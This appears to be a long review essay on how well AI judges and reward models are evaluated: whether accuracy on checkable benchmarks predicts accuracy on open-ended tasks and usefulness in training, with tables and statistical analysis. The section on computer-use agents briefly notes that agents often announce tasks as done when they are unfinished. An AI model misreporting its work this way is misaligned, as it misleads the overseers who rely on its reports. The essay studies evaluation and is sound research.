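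Ten of the 21 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Of seven people who also rated the pair, three chose A, three chose B and one chose neither. All seven agreed that A was more concise and that B was more vivid and told a better story.

A correctness test can measure whether a judge detects false claims in answers like these. Suppose researchers changed A to say that the loose pin was in the bowl-lift model, paired the altered version with the original, and labeled the original correct. A judge with knowledge of mixers would choose the original, but one without it might choose the altered version. Detecting such errors matters for advice, because a buyer who believed the false claim could choose the wrong machine.

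The test doesn't measure how judges weigh different qualities against each other. Suppose two judges consider only correctness, sturdiness and ease of use. The first weights them 3, 2 and 1, and the second weights them 3, 1 and 2. The altered and original versions of A differ only in correctness, so each judge scores the original 3 points higher and gets the pair right. Any positive weight on correctness would produce the same verdict.

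Now the judges compare the real responses, and both notice the same things. Neither response contains a false claim, A makes the better case on sturdiness, and B makes the better case on ease of use. A's lead over B is

$$\text{first judge: } 3 \times 0 + 2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

$$\text{second judge: } 3 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$$

The first judge prefers A and the second prefers B. Both could score 100% on a test made of pairs that differ only in correctness, so the test would not help anyone choose between the judges.

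Researchers can learn something about how a judge weighs different qualities by making it choose between correctness and another quality. RM-Bench does this when it pairs a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. A judge that values polish too highly will choose the wrong answer. But such a pair shows only how the judge weighs correctness against polish, not how it weighs sturdiness against ease of use when both responses are accurate.

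The buyer's needs can settle that trade-off. If the buyer had said they bake bread twice a week, A would be more useful, and a judge that still chose B for its lively story would be weighing the merits badly. If they had said they mainly make buttercream, B's point about the spatula would count for more. The buyer mentioned neither, so a reasonable judge could choose either response. To test how well a judge weighs merits, researchers would need questions in which users state their needs, accurate responses that meet those needs to different degrees, and verdicts from people who know the subject.

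## The same judges compared on checkable and open-ended tasks

Several studies have run the same judges on both checkable and open-ended tasks. The results show whether the judges are less accurate on open-ended tasks and whether their ranking changes. The ranking matters more to someone choosing between judges.

### Twenty-one judges on JudgeBench and Arena-Expert

Cao and colleagues made the widest comparison, scoring 21 judges on all 17 of their datasets. These include JudgeBench, which has correctness labels, and Arena-Expert, which has human votes on expert-level questions from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The table shows how often six of the judges matched the labels before the researchers adapted the judges to each dataset. The last column shows the average across the nine datasets with human preference labels, including Arena-Expert.

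| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert | Average of nine human-labelled datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 59.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 61.9% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.6% | 47.2% | 56.4% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest JudgeBench score of all 21 judges but tied for 15th place on Arena-Expert. Someone who chose it for its JudgeBench score would have got a judge that scored 7 points lower on the expert questions than Gemma-4-31B, which came first.

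Spearman's rank correlation shows whether this pair is typical. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a judge's two ranks and n is the number of judges, then for JudgeBench and Arena-Expert

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 475.5}{21 \times 440} \approx 0.69$$

Judges that do well on one dataset usually do well on the other. Kimi-K3 alone accounts for 210 of the 475.5, and without it the correlation is 0.82.

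Much of this correlation comes from very weak judges, which do badly on both kinds of task. Among the ten judges with the best JudgeBench scores, the correlation is only 0.09. Taken alone, that figure suggests that JudgeBench can identify poor judges but can't rank good ones.

However, the result depends heavily on Arena-Expert. Kimi-K3 ranks first again on the average of the nine human-labelled datasets. The rank correlation between that average and JudgeBench is 0.71 for all 21 judges and 0.79 for the ten best. The contrast between Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B is real on Arena-Expert, but it's a poor guide to human preferences in general.

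The samples are also small. The JudgeBench scores come from a held-out quarter of the data, only 154 pairs. The 95% margin of error is about ±4 points for Kimi-K3 and ±5 points for Gemma-4-31B, and the gap between them is eight pairs. Arena-Expert has 449 held-out pairs, and the gap there is 33 pairs.

Qwen3.5-4B beat Gemma-3-27B by 14 points on JudgeBench, but Gemma-3-27B did better on seven of the nine human-labelled datasets. Qwen may be good at working out answers, which matters more on JudgeBench than on the human-labelled datasets.

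The size of the drop in accuracy depends on the datasets compared. The 21 judges' average accuracy was 73.2% on JudgeBench and 59.6% on Arena-Expert. But it was 54.7% on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether responses follow instructions, and 71.1% on HelpSteer2, which has human preference labels. Cao and colleagues warn that their grouping of datasets does not cleanly separate objective from subjective judgments, because people's votes can also depend on correctness.

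### One set of answers and three rubrics

JudgeBench and Arena-Expert differ in their questions, responses and labels, so any of these could explain why a judge's score changes between them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, removed most of these differences by changing only the rubric.

Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, each scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. They used three rubrics. Task quality covers constraints that a rater can verify, linguistic acceptability covers the language of the answer, and hallucination covers whether the answer contains made-up content.

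The study measures agreement by the correlation between two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Rubric | Judge and person | Two people | Judge's agreement as a share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

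The judges came much closer to the human agreement level on task quality than on the other two rubrics. The answers, judges and raters were the same for all three rubrics, so harder questions or different raters can't explain the gap.

The comparison is fair only if judges and people are measured the same way. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges' task-quality scores with the average of all three people, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the human level of 0.474. But an average of three people contains less random error than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. The researchers therefore set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. On task quality, the best of the five judges then did slightly better than the person, although the judges as a group did not. On the other two rubrics, even the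 best judge did worse.

The study's weakness is how it classifies the rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues call both linguistic acceptability and hallucination subjective, but whether an answer invents a government health scheme is a question of fact, even if a rater has to look it up. Without the hallucination rubric, the comparison between checkable and subjective judgments rests on one rubric of each kind.

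The hallucination result suggests another explanation, which is that the judges may have lacked the knowledge they needed. A rater can often check a task constraint by reading the question and the answer, but has to know the subject to spot an invention and has to know Odia to judge whether a sentence sounds natural. If the judges lacked this knowledge, they might do better on the same rubrics in English. That would still be a failure of transfer, but it would be caused by missing knowledge rather than the lack of a single right answer.

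### Whether an agent finished and how well it worked

A similar contrast exists for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of agents attempting tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people marked each recording as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. For the 440 successes, people also graded how efficiently the agent had worked and how well it had kept to what the user wanted. For example, opening the wrong menu first would lower the grade for efficiency, and briefly putting an unwanted item in a shopping cart would lower the grade for keeping to what the user wanted.

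The researchers tested 27 judges. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the basic verdict, with 89.7% correct. GPT-5.5 did best on the quality grades, but scored only 63.5.

The two figures use different measures. The 63.5 is the average of the shares of cases the judge got right at each grade, so a judge that always gave the same grade would score 50. GPT-5.5's equivalent score for deciding whether the agent had finished is 89.8, about 26 points higher than its score for grading how well the agent had worked.

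Part of that loss comes from where the judges set the thresholds between grades. But GPT-5.5 also had trouble telling good runs from mediocre ones. On a measure that ignores the thresholds and depends only on how often the judge rates the better of two runs higher, it scored 66.7, while guessing would again score 50.

The order of the judges changed much less. For the seven judges with published scores on both tasks, the rank correlation is 0.86, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took the top two places on each. Judges that did better on the basic verdict also tended to grade quality better, but this is a small sample, and Sun and colleagues trained two of the seven.

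The same study also shows that scores can fall this much on a task that doesn't require open-ended judgment. The researchers picked out 284 especially difficult recordings, mostly ones on which the human raters had initially disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8's score for judging success or failure fell to 69.7% on these recordings. Since 70% of them were failures, a judge that marked every recording as a failure would have done equally well.

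Most of the judges' mistakes were accepting unfinished work, often when the agent had announced that it was done. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account: removing its written thoughts and actions lowered their performance by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing which screenshots they saw made almost no difference. An agent's claim of success is poor evidence whether or not the task has an answer key.

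### Creative writing

AI judges get their lowest scores on open-ended work in creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by AI models. The researchers first removed responses with factual inconsistencies, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

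Four reward models that output only a number matched the label 52.7% of the time on average, and fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing gives 50%, so most of these models seem to be only slightly better than chance at predicting which text the annotators would prefer.

Individual judges differed widely from these averages, however. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both well above chance given 1,200 pairs, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Scores for single genres vary even more, but some are based on very few texts. Gemini's 34.8% on English scripts, for example, appears to come from about 23 pairs.

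The paper's highest accuracy, 81.8%, comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English only. The abstract attributes this figure to "generative reward models", which write out their reasoning before they choose. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two other models of this type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. One model's high score is not enough to show that written reasoning improves accuracy.

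Another problem is that AceMath-7B, a reward model built for mathematics, and the much larger reward model Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in seven of eight genres and the same average, 46.8%. Models this different are unlikely to match so closely, so one row may be a copying error. Leaving both rows out raises the group's average only from 52.7% to 54.7%, so the main finding still holds.

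The paper also contrasts its results with the 95% accuracy that reward models reach on RewardBench, and describes a fall of 42 points. But this compares the best results on one benchmark with the average of four models on another, so it doesn't show how far any particular model fell. RewardBench is also easy for current models. The 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested averaged 87.5% on it and 73.2% on JudgeBench.

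Judges did better on stories by people. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write in response to prompts. The label is the story with more upvotes. The dataset includes a pair only if both stories have at least 10 upvotes, the gap between them is clear, and the winner was posted later, so its lead can't come from having had more time to collect votes. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the votes 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%, while small open models scored 56–60%.

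*LitBench* has no checkable tasks, so it can't show whether judges are less accurate on open-ended work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on it, well above the 55.7% that its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench. The gap shows how much a result on "creative writing" depends on the texts and labels. The upvotes that LitBench uses as labels may be easier to predict because they reward twists and jokes, which Fein and colleagues noticed in many of the winning stories.

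The two studies' findings on reasoning also conflict. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model to explain its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

### Judges that prefer AI text to an expert's

When a judge is used in training, a consistent bias matters more than random error, because the model learns to repeat whatever the judge overrates. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a bias in academic writing. The researchers removed one section from a published paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then compared the replacement with the original. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges, and showed each pair in both orders.

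The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When a judge instead scored each version against a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped create, the AI version scored higher every time.

A plausible reason is that the rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results and to reward a section for mentioning them. A model that squeezed the whole paper into its introduction would therefore score well, while an author who deliberately left the details for later would lose marks.

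Li and colleagues then had a model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until human text scored higher. On papers not used in this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for AI sections. The revised rubrics rewarded choosing what to include and keeping to the purpose of the section.

The researchers assumed that the published section is better. That is reasonable on average, because they chose high-quality papers, but no readers compared the two versions blind. Some of the AI sections may have been clearer. The revised rubrics can't resolve this, because the researchers selected them for favouring human text. The rubrics do show that a judge's verdict on the same sections can reverse when its criteria change, which fits the finding that judges weigh a response's qualities differently.

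In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred sections from a model trained with the revised rubrics to those from the untrained model by 16 to 2. This suggests that the revised rubrics reward something readers value, although the only readers were the researchers, and the sections came from their own papers.

### Higher scores on chat than on reasoning

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It tested 24 reward models and judges on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right response in 73.1% of chat comparisons and 65.9% of reasoning comparisons. All 11 models in the main results table did better on chat than on reasoning, though the reasoning category consists of mathematics and coding.

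The way the responses were labeled explains the result. Zhou and Li generated four responses to each question in different styles, then rewrote the question to call for one of them. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. The response in the requested style is labeled as the right one. In mathematics and coding, the researchers checked every response and kept only correct ones, so the responses being compared never differed in correctness.

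*RMGAP* is therefore evidence against the idea that judges are good at assessing mathematics in general. It does not show whether they are better at recognising correct answers than at assessing other qualities. If a company wanted its judge to pick the mathematics explanation best suited to a ten-year-old, the judge's score for picking correct answers would not be a reliable guide to how well it would do.

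The benchmark also comes close to the kind of test required for the stand mixer example, in which users state their needs and several accurate responses meet them to different degrees. But the verdicts come from how language models built the items, and people inspected only a fifth of the items. Most models in the main table are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Whether disagreement among people explains the low scores

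The main alternative explanation for low scores on open-ended tasks is that people disagreed about the labels, which limits how well any judge can match the labels.

A simple model shows what to expect if this is the whole explanation. Suppose most people would prefer one response in each pair, but a share e of the labels go the other way because of who happened to vote. A judge that picks the generally preferred response with probability A will match the labels with probability

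$$A_{\text{observed}} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e$$

If 30% of labels disagree with the correct answer, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 66% and one with a true accuracy of 75% scores 60%. This disagreement moves both scores towards 50% and closer together, but it doesn't change their order.

Results on Arena-Expert partly fit this pattern. The 21 judges ranked in broadly the same order on both benchmarks, but their scores spanned 45 points on JudgeBench and only 19 on Arena-Expert. Gemma-4-31B fell from 88.3% to 66.4%. Disagreement among voters could explain that whole drop only if about 29% of the Arena-Expert labels went against the general view, and two voters would then agree on only 59% of pairs. On MT-bench, people agreed 81% of the time when the researchers left out ties. At that level of agreement, Gemma-4-31B should have scored about 80% on Arena-Expert.

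Nobody has published how often people agree on those Arena-Expert pairs, so the comparison with MT-bench is only suggestive. Harder questions may well divide people more. Cao and colleagues did ask seven people to rate 23 pairs, and two raters chose the same response 62% of the time. But the researchers had selected most of those pairs because AI judges disagreed about them.

Adapting the judges by fitting new attribute weights to the votes raised average accuracy on MT-bench from 62.1% to 78.5%, so the votes had a pattern the judges had been missing. The same method raised accuracy on Arena-Expert only from 59.6% to 60.2%. Arena-Expert's labels may contain little more that anyone could predict, or their pattern may be too complicated for a fixed set of weights.

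Random disagreement cannot explain every result. It would not make Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen3.5-4B on most of the human-labelled datasets after losing by 14 points on JudgeBench. It also would not push a judge's score far below 50% on 600 pairs, yet o3 matched only 42.0% of the labels on the Chinese part of WritingPreferenceBench, which has that many. Its preferences may have differed consistently from those of the annotators. A strong preference for whichever text came first could also produce this score, if the better text usually came second.

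Even without a measured human agreement level, a high score by one model limits how much disagreement can explain. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B matched 81.8% of the English labels in WritingPreferenceBench, so under the simple model at most about 18% of them can be unpredictable. The 14 prompted judges averaged 55.5% in English. Correcting for that many unpredictable labels raises their average only to about 59%:

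$$A = \frac{0.555 - 0.182}{1 - 2 \times 0.182} \approx 0.59$$

So disagreement among the annotators explains little of the judges' poor performance. But the labels could still be predictable for reasons other than quality. In English, for instance, the lengths of the preferred texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. A model could use such a pattern to predict the labels without recognising good writing.

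The same reasoning applies to *LitBench*, where trained reward models matched 78% of the votes and the best prompted judge matched 73%. The 5-point gap can't come from disagreement among Reddit users, since both were scored against the same votes. But training on earlier votes from the same forum may have fitted the reward models to that forum's tastes, which a judge for another audience wouldn't need to match.

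For computer-use agents, Sun and colleagues found that two raters agreed on success or failure 83.3% of the time before the senior reviewers stepped in. That figure does not cover the grades for efficiency and keeping to the task, on which people may have agreed less, so some of the 26-point fall could come from disagreement among raters. The labels in the academic writing experiment record who wrote each section, so they aren't affected by disagreement among voters, but using them to test judges requires assuming that the expert's version is better.

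Mukherjee and colleagues offer the best test, because they measured human agreement on the same answers and rubrics they gave the judges. The correlation between people's ratings fell by a quarter, from 0.474 for task quality to 0.357 for linguistic acceptability. But the correlation between judges and people fell by half, from 0.418 to 0.207, so disagreement among people accounts for only part of the drop.

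A standard correction makes this more exact. Suppose each person's score combines a view that all the raters share with that person's own random error. If two people correlate at $r_{HH}$, a judge that knew the shared view perfectly would correlate with one person at $\sqrt{r_{HH}}$. This is higher than $r_{HH}$ because only one of the two sets of scores contains errors. A judge's correlation with the shared view, $r_{\text{shared}}$, can therefore be estimated from its correlation with individual people, $r_{JH}$:

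$$r_{\text{shared}} = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{HH}}}$$

This correction gives 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations. If the judges had followed the shared view of linguistic acceptability as closely as they followed that of task quality, their correlation with individual people would have been about 0.36 instead of 0.21. On task quality, the judges came close to the agreement between two people (the 88% figure), but the corrected figure of 0.61 is still far from the best that a judge could do.

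The remaining gap was found with five judges and three rubrics in eight Indian languages, and it does not establish a general rule about open-ended work. In the original MT-bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another, on questions that included writing and roleplay. Judges have also matched experts in some professional fields when given detailed rubrics. But MT-bench included some easy comparisons, such as paragraphs from Vicuna against three repeated lines from LLaMA, where almost any reader would pick the same winner. WritingPreferenceBench removed texts with obvious faults before anyone compared them, so its comparisons are more like a developer's choice between two competent drafts.

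## Whether scores on checkable tasks predict usefulness in training and selection

A test on checkable tasks can still be useful for open-ended work if the judges that score highest on it also do that work best. Researchers can check this by giving several judges the same job, such as training a model or choosing among its responses, and comparing the results with the judges' test scores. Most of these experiments use reward models.

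### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had people vote on the resulting models. They chose reward models that were popular, recent and high-scoring on the original RewardBench.

The team collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the mathematics set MATH. Llama wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and every reward model scored all 16. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest with another drawn at random. They then trained one copy of Llama on each set of pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. The copies differed only in which reward model had labelled their training data.

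For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies with one another and with unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. The researchers turned the 12,190 votes into a score for each copy:

| Reward model | Accuracy on preference labels | Average accuracy on correctness labels | Accuracy on MATH | Arena score of the copy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
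| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

The original Llama scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. Voters would prefer the best copy to the worst about 56% of the time, given the 44-point gap between them.

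Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on preference labels predicts the votes best. They found that correctness labels do less well overall, and that mathematics is the best single domain. In the table, the correlation with Arena scores is about 0.71 for preference accuracy, 0.60 to 0.66 for average correctness accuracy (depending on rounding) and 0.75 for mathematics.

The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, but nine reward models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r among n models is

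$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With n = 9, the 95% confidence interval for r = 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The test could therefore be an excellent or a poor guide, and the differences between correlations of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.75 mean very little. The results also depend heavily on Athene-RM-70B, which came first in every column. Without it, the correlations fall to roughly 0.55 for preference accuracy, 0.4 for correctness and 0.6 for mathematics.

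The preference labels had an advantage in this comparison because they came from Chatbot Arena, as did most of the training prompts and all of the final votes. The correctness labels came from exams, code and other benchmarks, but correctness accuracy still did nearly as well. It can also add information that preference accuracy misses. The reward model OffsetBias matched the preference labels slightly less often than a rule of always choosing the longer response, which scored 59.8%, but it had the second-highest average on correctness labels, and the copy it trained came fourth.

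People's votes partly reflect a response's length and formatting, so the researchers also calculated Arena scores that adjust for both. They report that this slightly lowered the correlations for preference labels and didn't change those for correctness labels. In the published scores, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.66 for preference accuracy and by 0.02 or 0.03 for correctness and mathematics. A larger fall for preference labels makes sense because correctness labels don't depend on style, but nine models are too few to establish a difference this small.

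Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so those scores varied little. A test that separates good reward models from bad ones may fail to rank a group of good ones, just as JudgeBench poorly ranked the top ten judges on Arena-Expert.

This experiment is unusually relevant because it measured people's opinions of ordinary chatbot conversations. It offers some support for using correctness scores to choose a reward model for open-ended work, but it covers only one small language model, one training method (DPO) and reward models from 2024. In DPO, the reward model labels a fixed set of responses before training begins. In other kinds of reinforcement learning, it scores new responses throughout training, so the language model has more opportunity to learn responses that the reward model mistakenly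 scores too highly.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested selection on a much larger scale. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model with no preference training, write 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks.

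The outcome tasks have the same selection bias as the tests of judges. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, HumanEval+ contains programming tasks, PopQA asks for facts, BIG-Bench Hard consists mostly of reasoning puzzles, and IFEval tests whether responses follow precise instructions. All six have answer keys or automatic checks. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses general requests, but an AI judge scores the responses. The correlation of 0.87 therefore mostly measures how closely reward models' accuracy on one set of labelled tasks is related to their usefulness on other checkable tasks.

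AlpacaEval 2 makes up only a seventh of the average, so the overall correlation could be high even if RewardBench 2 scores did not predict performance on general requests. A high correlation with AlpacaEval 2 alone would also be hard to interpret, since the reward model and the AI judge might share a preference that people don't have.

The choice of outcomes also affects which parts of RewardBench 2 seem useful. Factuality scores had the highest correlation with the outcomes, and mathematics scores predicted results in mathematics and code well. The focus and ties domains had lower correlations. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven benchmarks directly tests the skills those domains measure. Someone who used the correlations to shorten the test might drop focus, the domain with the most general requests, because the benchmarks include so few requests of that kind.

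The researchers also chose the language model to suit the experiment. They tried stronger ones, but too many of the 16 responses were right, leaving little room for a reward model to improve the selection. Using a weaker model makes differences between reward models easier to see, but it exaggerates how much the choice of reward model would matter to a developer whose language model already gets most of these questions right.

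The result is strong evidence, though, that RewardBench 2 predicts which reward models will choose well among answers to new mathematics or factual questions. The 113 reward models include variants the team trained from the same few base models, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent models would. They also cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

### When the best selector is a poor trainer

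Malik and colleagues got a different result when they used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested the language model on nine tasks, on which it averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result of choosing from 16 responses | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
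| Built from Tulu models, with matching training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu models, deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with different training data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 correctly identified the three reward models that the researchers had deliberately made poor by reversing preference labels in their training data. Among the nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models, however, scores on the test differed by up to 19 points, while the models trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points. The best of the trained models, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored just 55.6 on the test.

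Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest test score (72.9) was also the best at choosing from 16 responses, but training with it raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gain to the reward model's lineage, since it came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the language model was a Tulu model. They found the same gap when they changed how strongly training held the language model to its original behaviour.

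The correlation between test score and training result is about 0.72 across all 17 runs, but about −0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. The test can therefore look useful or misleading, depending on whether the comparison includes reward models that no developer would use.

A reward model does not generally seem to need to share a lineage with the model it trains. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model from the InternLM2 family trained the third-best copy of Llama, although with DPO rather than PPO. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained Qwen models using PPO and a reward model built on Llama, with large gains. It is safer to conclude that a reward model's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and the training set-up.

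### Training rewards from checkable and open-ended tasks

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of task improves a model on the other. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times, each time on 5,000 prompts, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions in many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a stored one, or from a reward model that was not given the right answer.

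MATH500 and HumanEval, which test mathematics and code, have automatic checks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and here the figures are win rates according to an AI judge:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
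| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every version improved by a similar amount in mathematics and code. Training on chat raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier that checks answers against a key, though training with the verifier gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems. On open-ended requests, however, models trained with a verifier improved much less than the one trained on chat with a reward model. The pattern was the same with a larger base model, Qwen3-8B.

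This finding is about what the trained models learned. Yin and colleagues did not test any judge's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a judge that is accurate in mathematics is also accurate on essays. The gain from training on mathematics prompts also doesn't prove that the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because training on chat prompts produced the same gain.

The study shows why the choice of outcome matters when researchers compare judges. If mathematics and code scores rise by about the same amount under very different rewards, researchers can't learn much from them about which reward is better. Training with the verifier and training with the chat reward model gave almost the same score on MATH500, but their scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 31 points apart. The levelling-off in the experiment by Malik and colleagues may partly have the same cause. The choice of reward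 still matters, since their deliberately poor reward models gave much worse results.

One part of the study comes closer to a test of judges. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models from the same series, and Malik and colleagues give RewardBench 2 scores for all three:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | AlpacaEval 2 after training | Arena-Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
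| Skywork-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-V2, 4B | 75.5 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 74.7 | 54.0 | 80.3 |

The highest-scoring of the three reward models gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2 and the worst on Arena-Hard. Three reward models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but a lead of about nine points on the test didn't guarantee a better model for open-ended requests.

Both open-ended outcomes also depend on AI judges, mainly Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though it still beat the two models trained with verifiers. The agreement between judges makes this ranking more credible. But a reward model may teach a language model to write in a way that AI judges in general overrate, and using a second AI judge wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

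### Why a less accurate judge can train a better model

Test scores might fail to predict training results because the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Even when the tasks match, accuracy can be a poor guide, because training depends on more than how often a judge is right.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives a mathematical reason. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each possible response y has a score $\ell(y)$ that determines its probability $\pi(y)$. If the response earns reward r(y) and the current average reward is V, then training changes its score at the rate

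$$\frac{d\ell(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

Training therefore pushes hardest towards responses that are both better than average and already common. Suppose a model gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards the excellent response is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as strong. Training can then settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to move away from it.

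Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, the push towards the excellent response rises to 0.020, and the mediocre one gets a slight push downwards. The mistake helps the model being trained reach the excellent response sooner, but an accuracy test that pairs the mediocre response with a bad one would still lower the reward model's score.

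In the same paper, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, mostly using general prompts. For each language model, the rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the improvement they produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. The correlation usually rose when the researchers stopped penalising errors that their theory predicts are harmless, but it stayed below 0.4.

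The researchers measured accuracy on the training prompts themselves, so a mismatch between checkable and open-ended tasks can't explain the low correlations. However, they used another reward model to stand in for true quality. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses, but the researchers did not have people judge them.

A judge can also be accurate but grade too coarsely to be useful in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. An AI judge graded each response against a rubric, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The training method compares eight responses to the same question, so if all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

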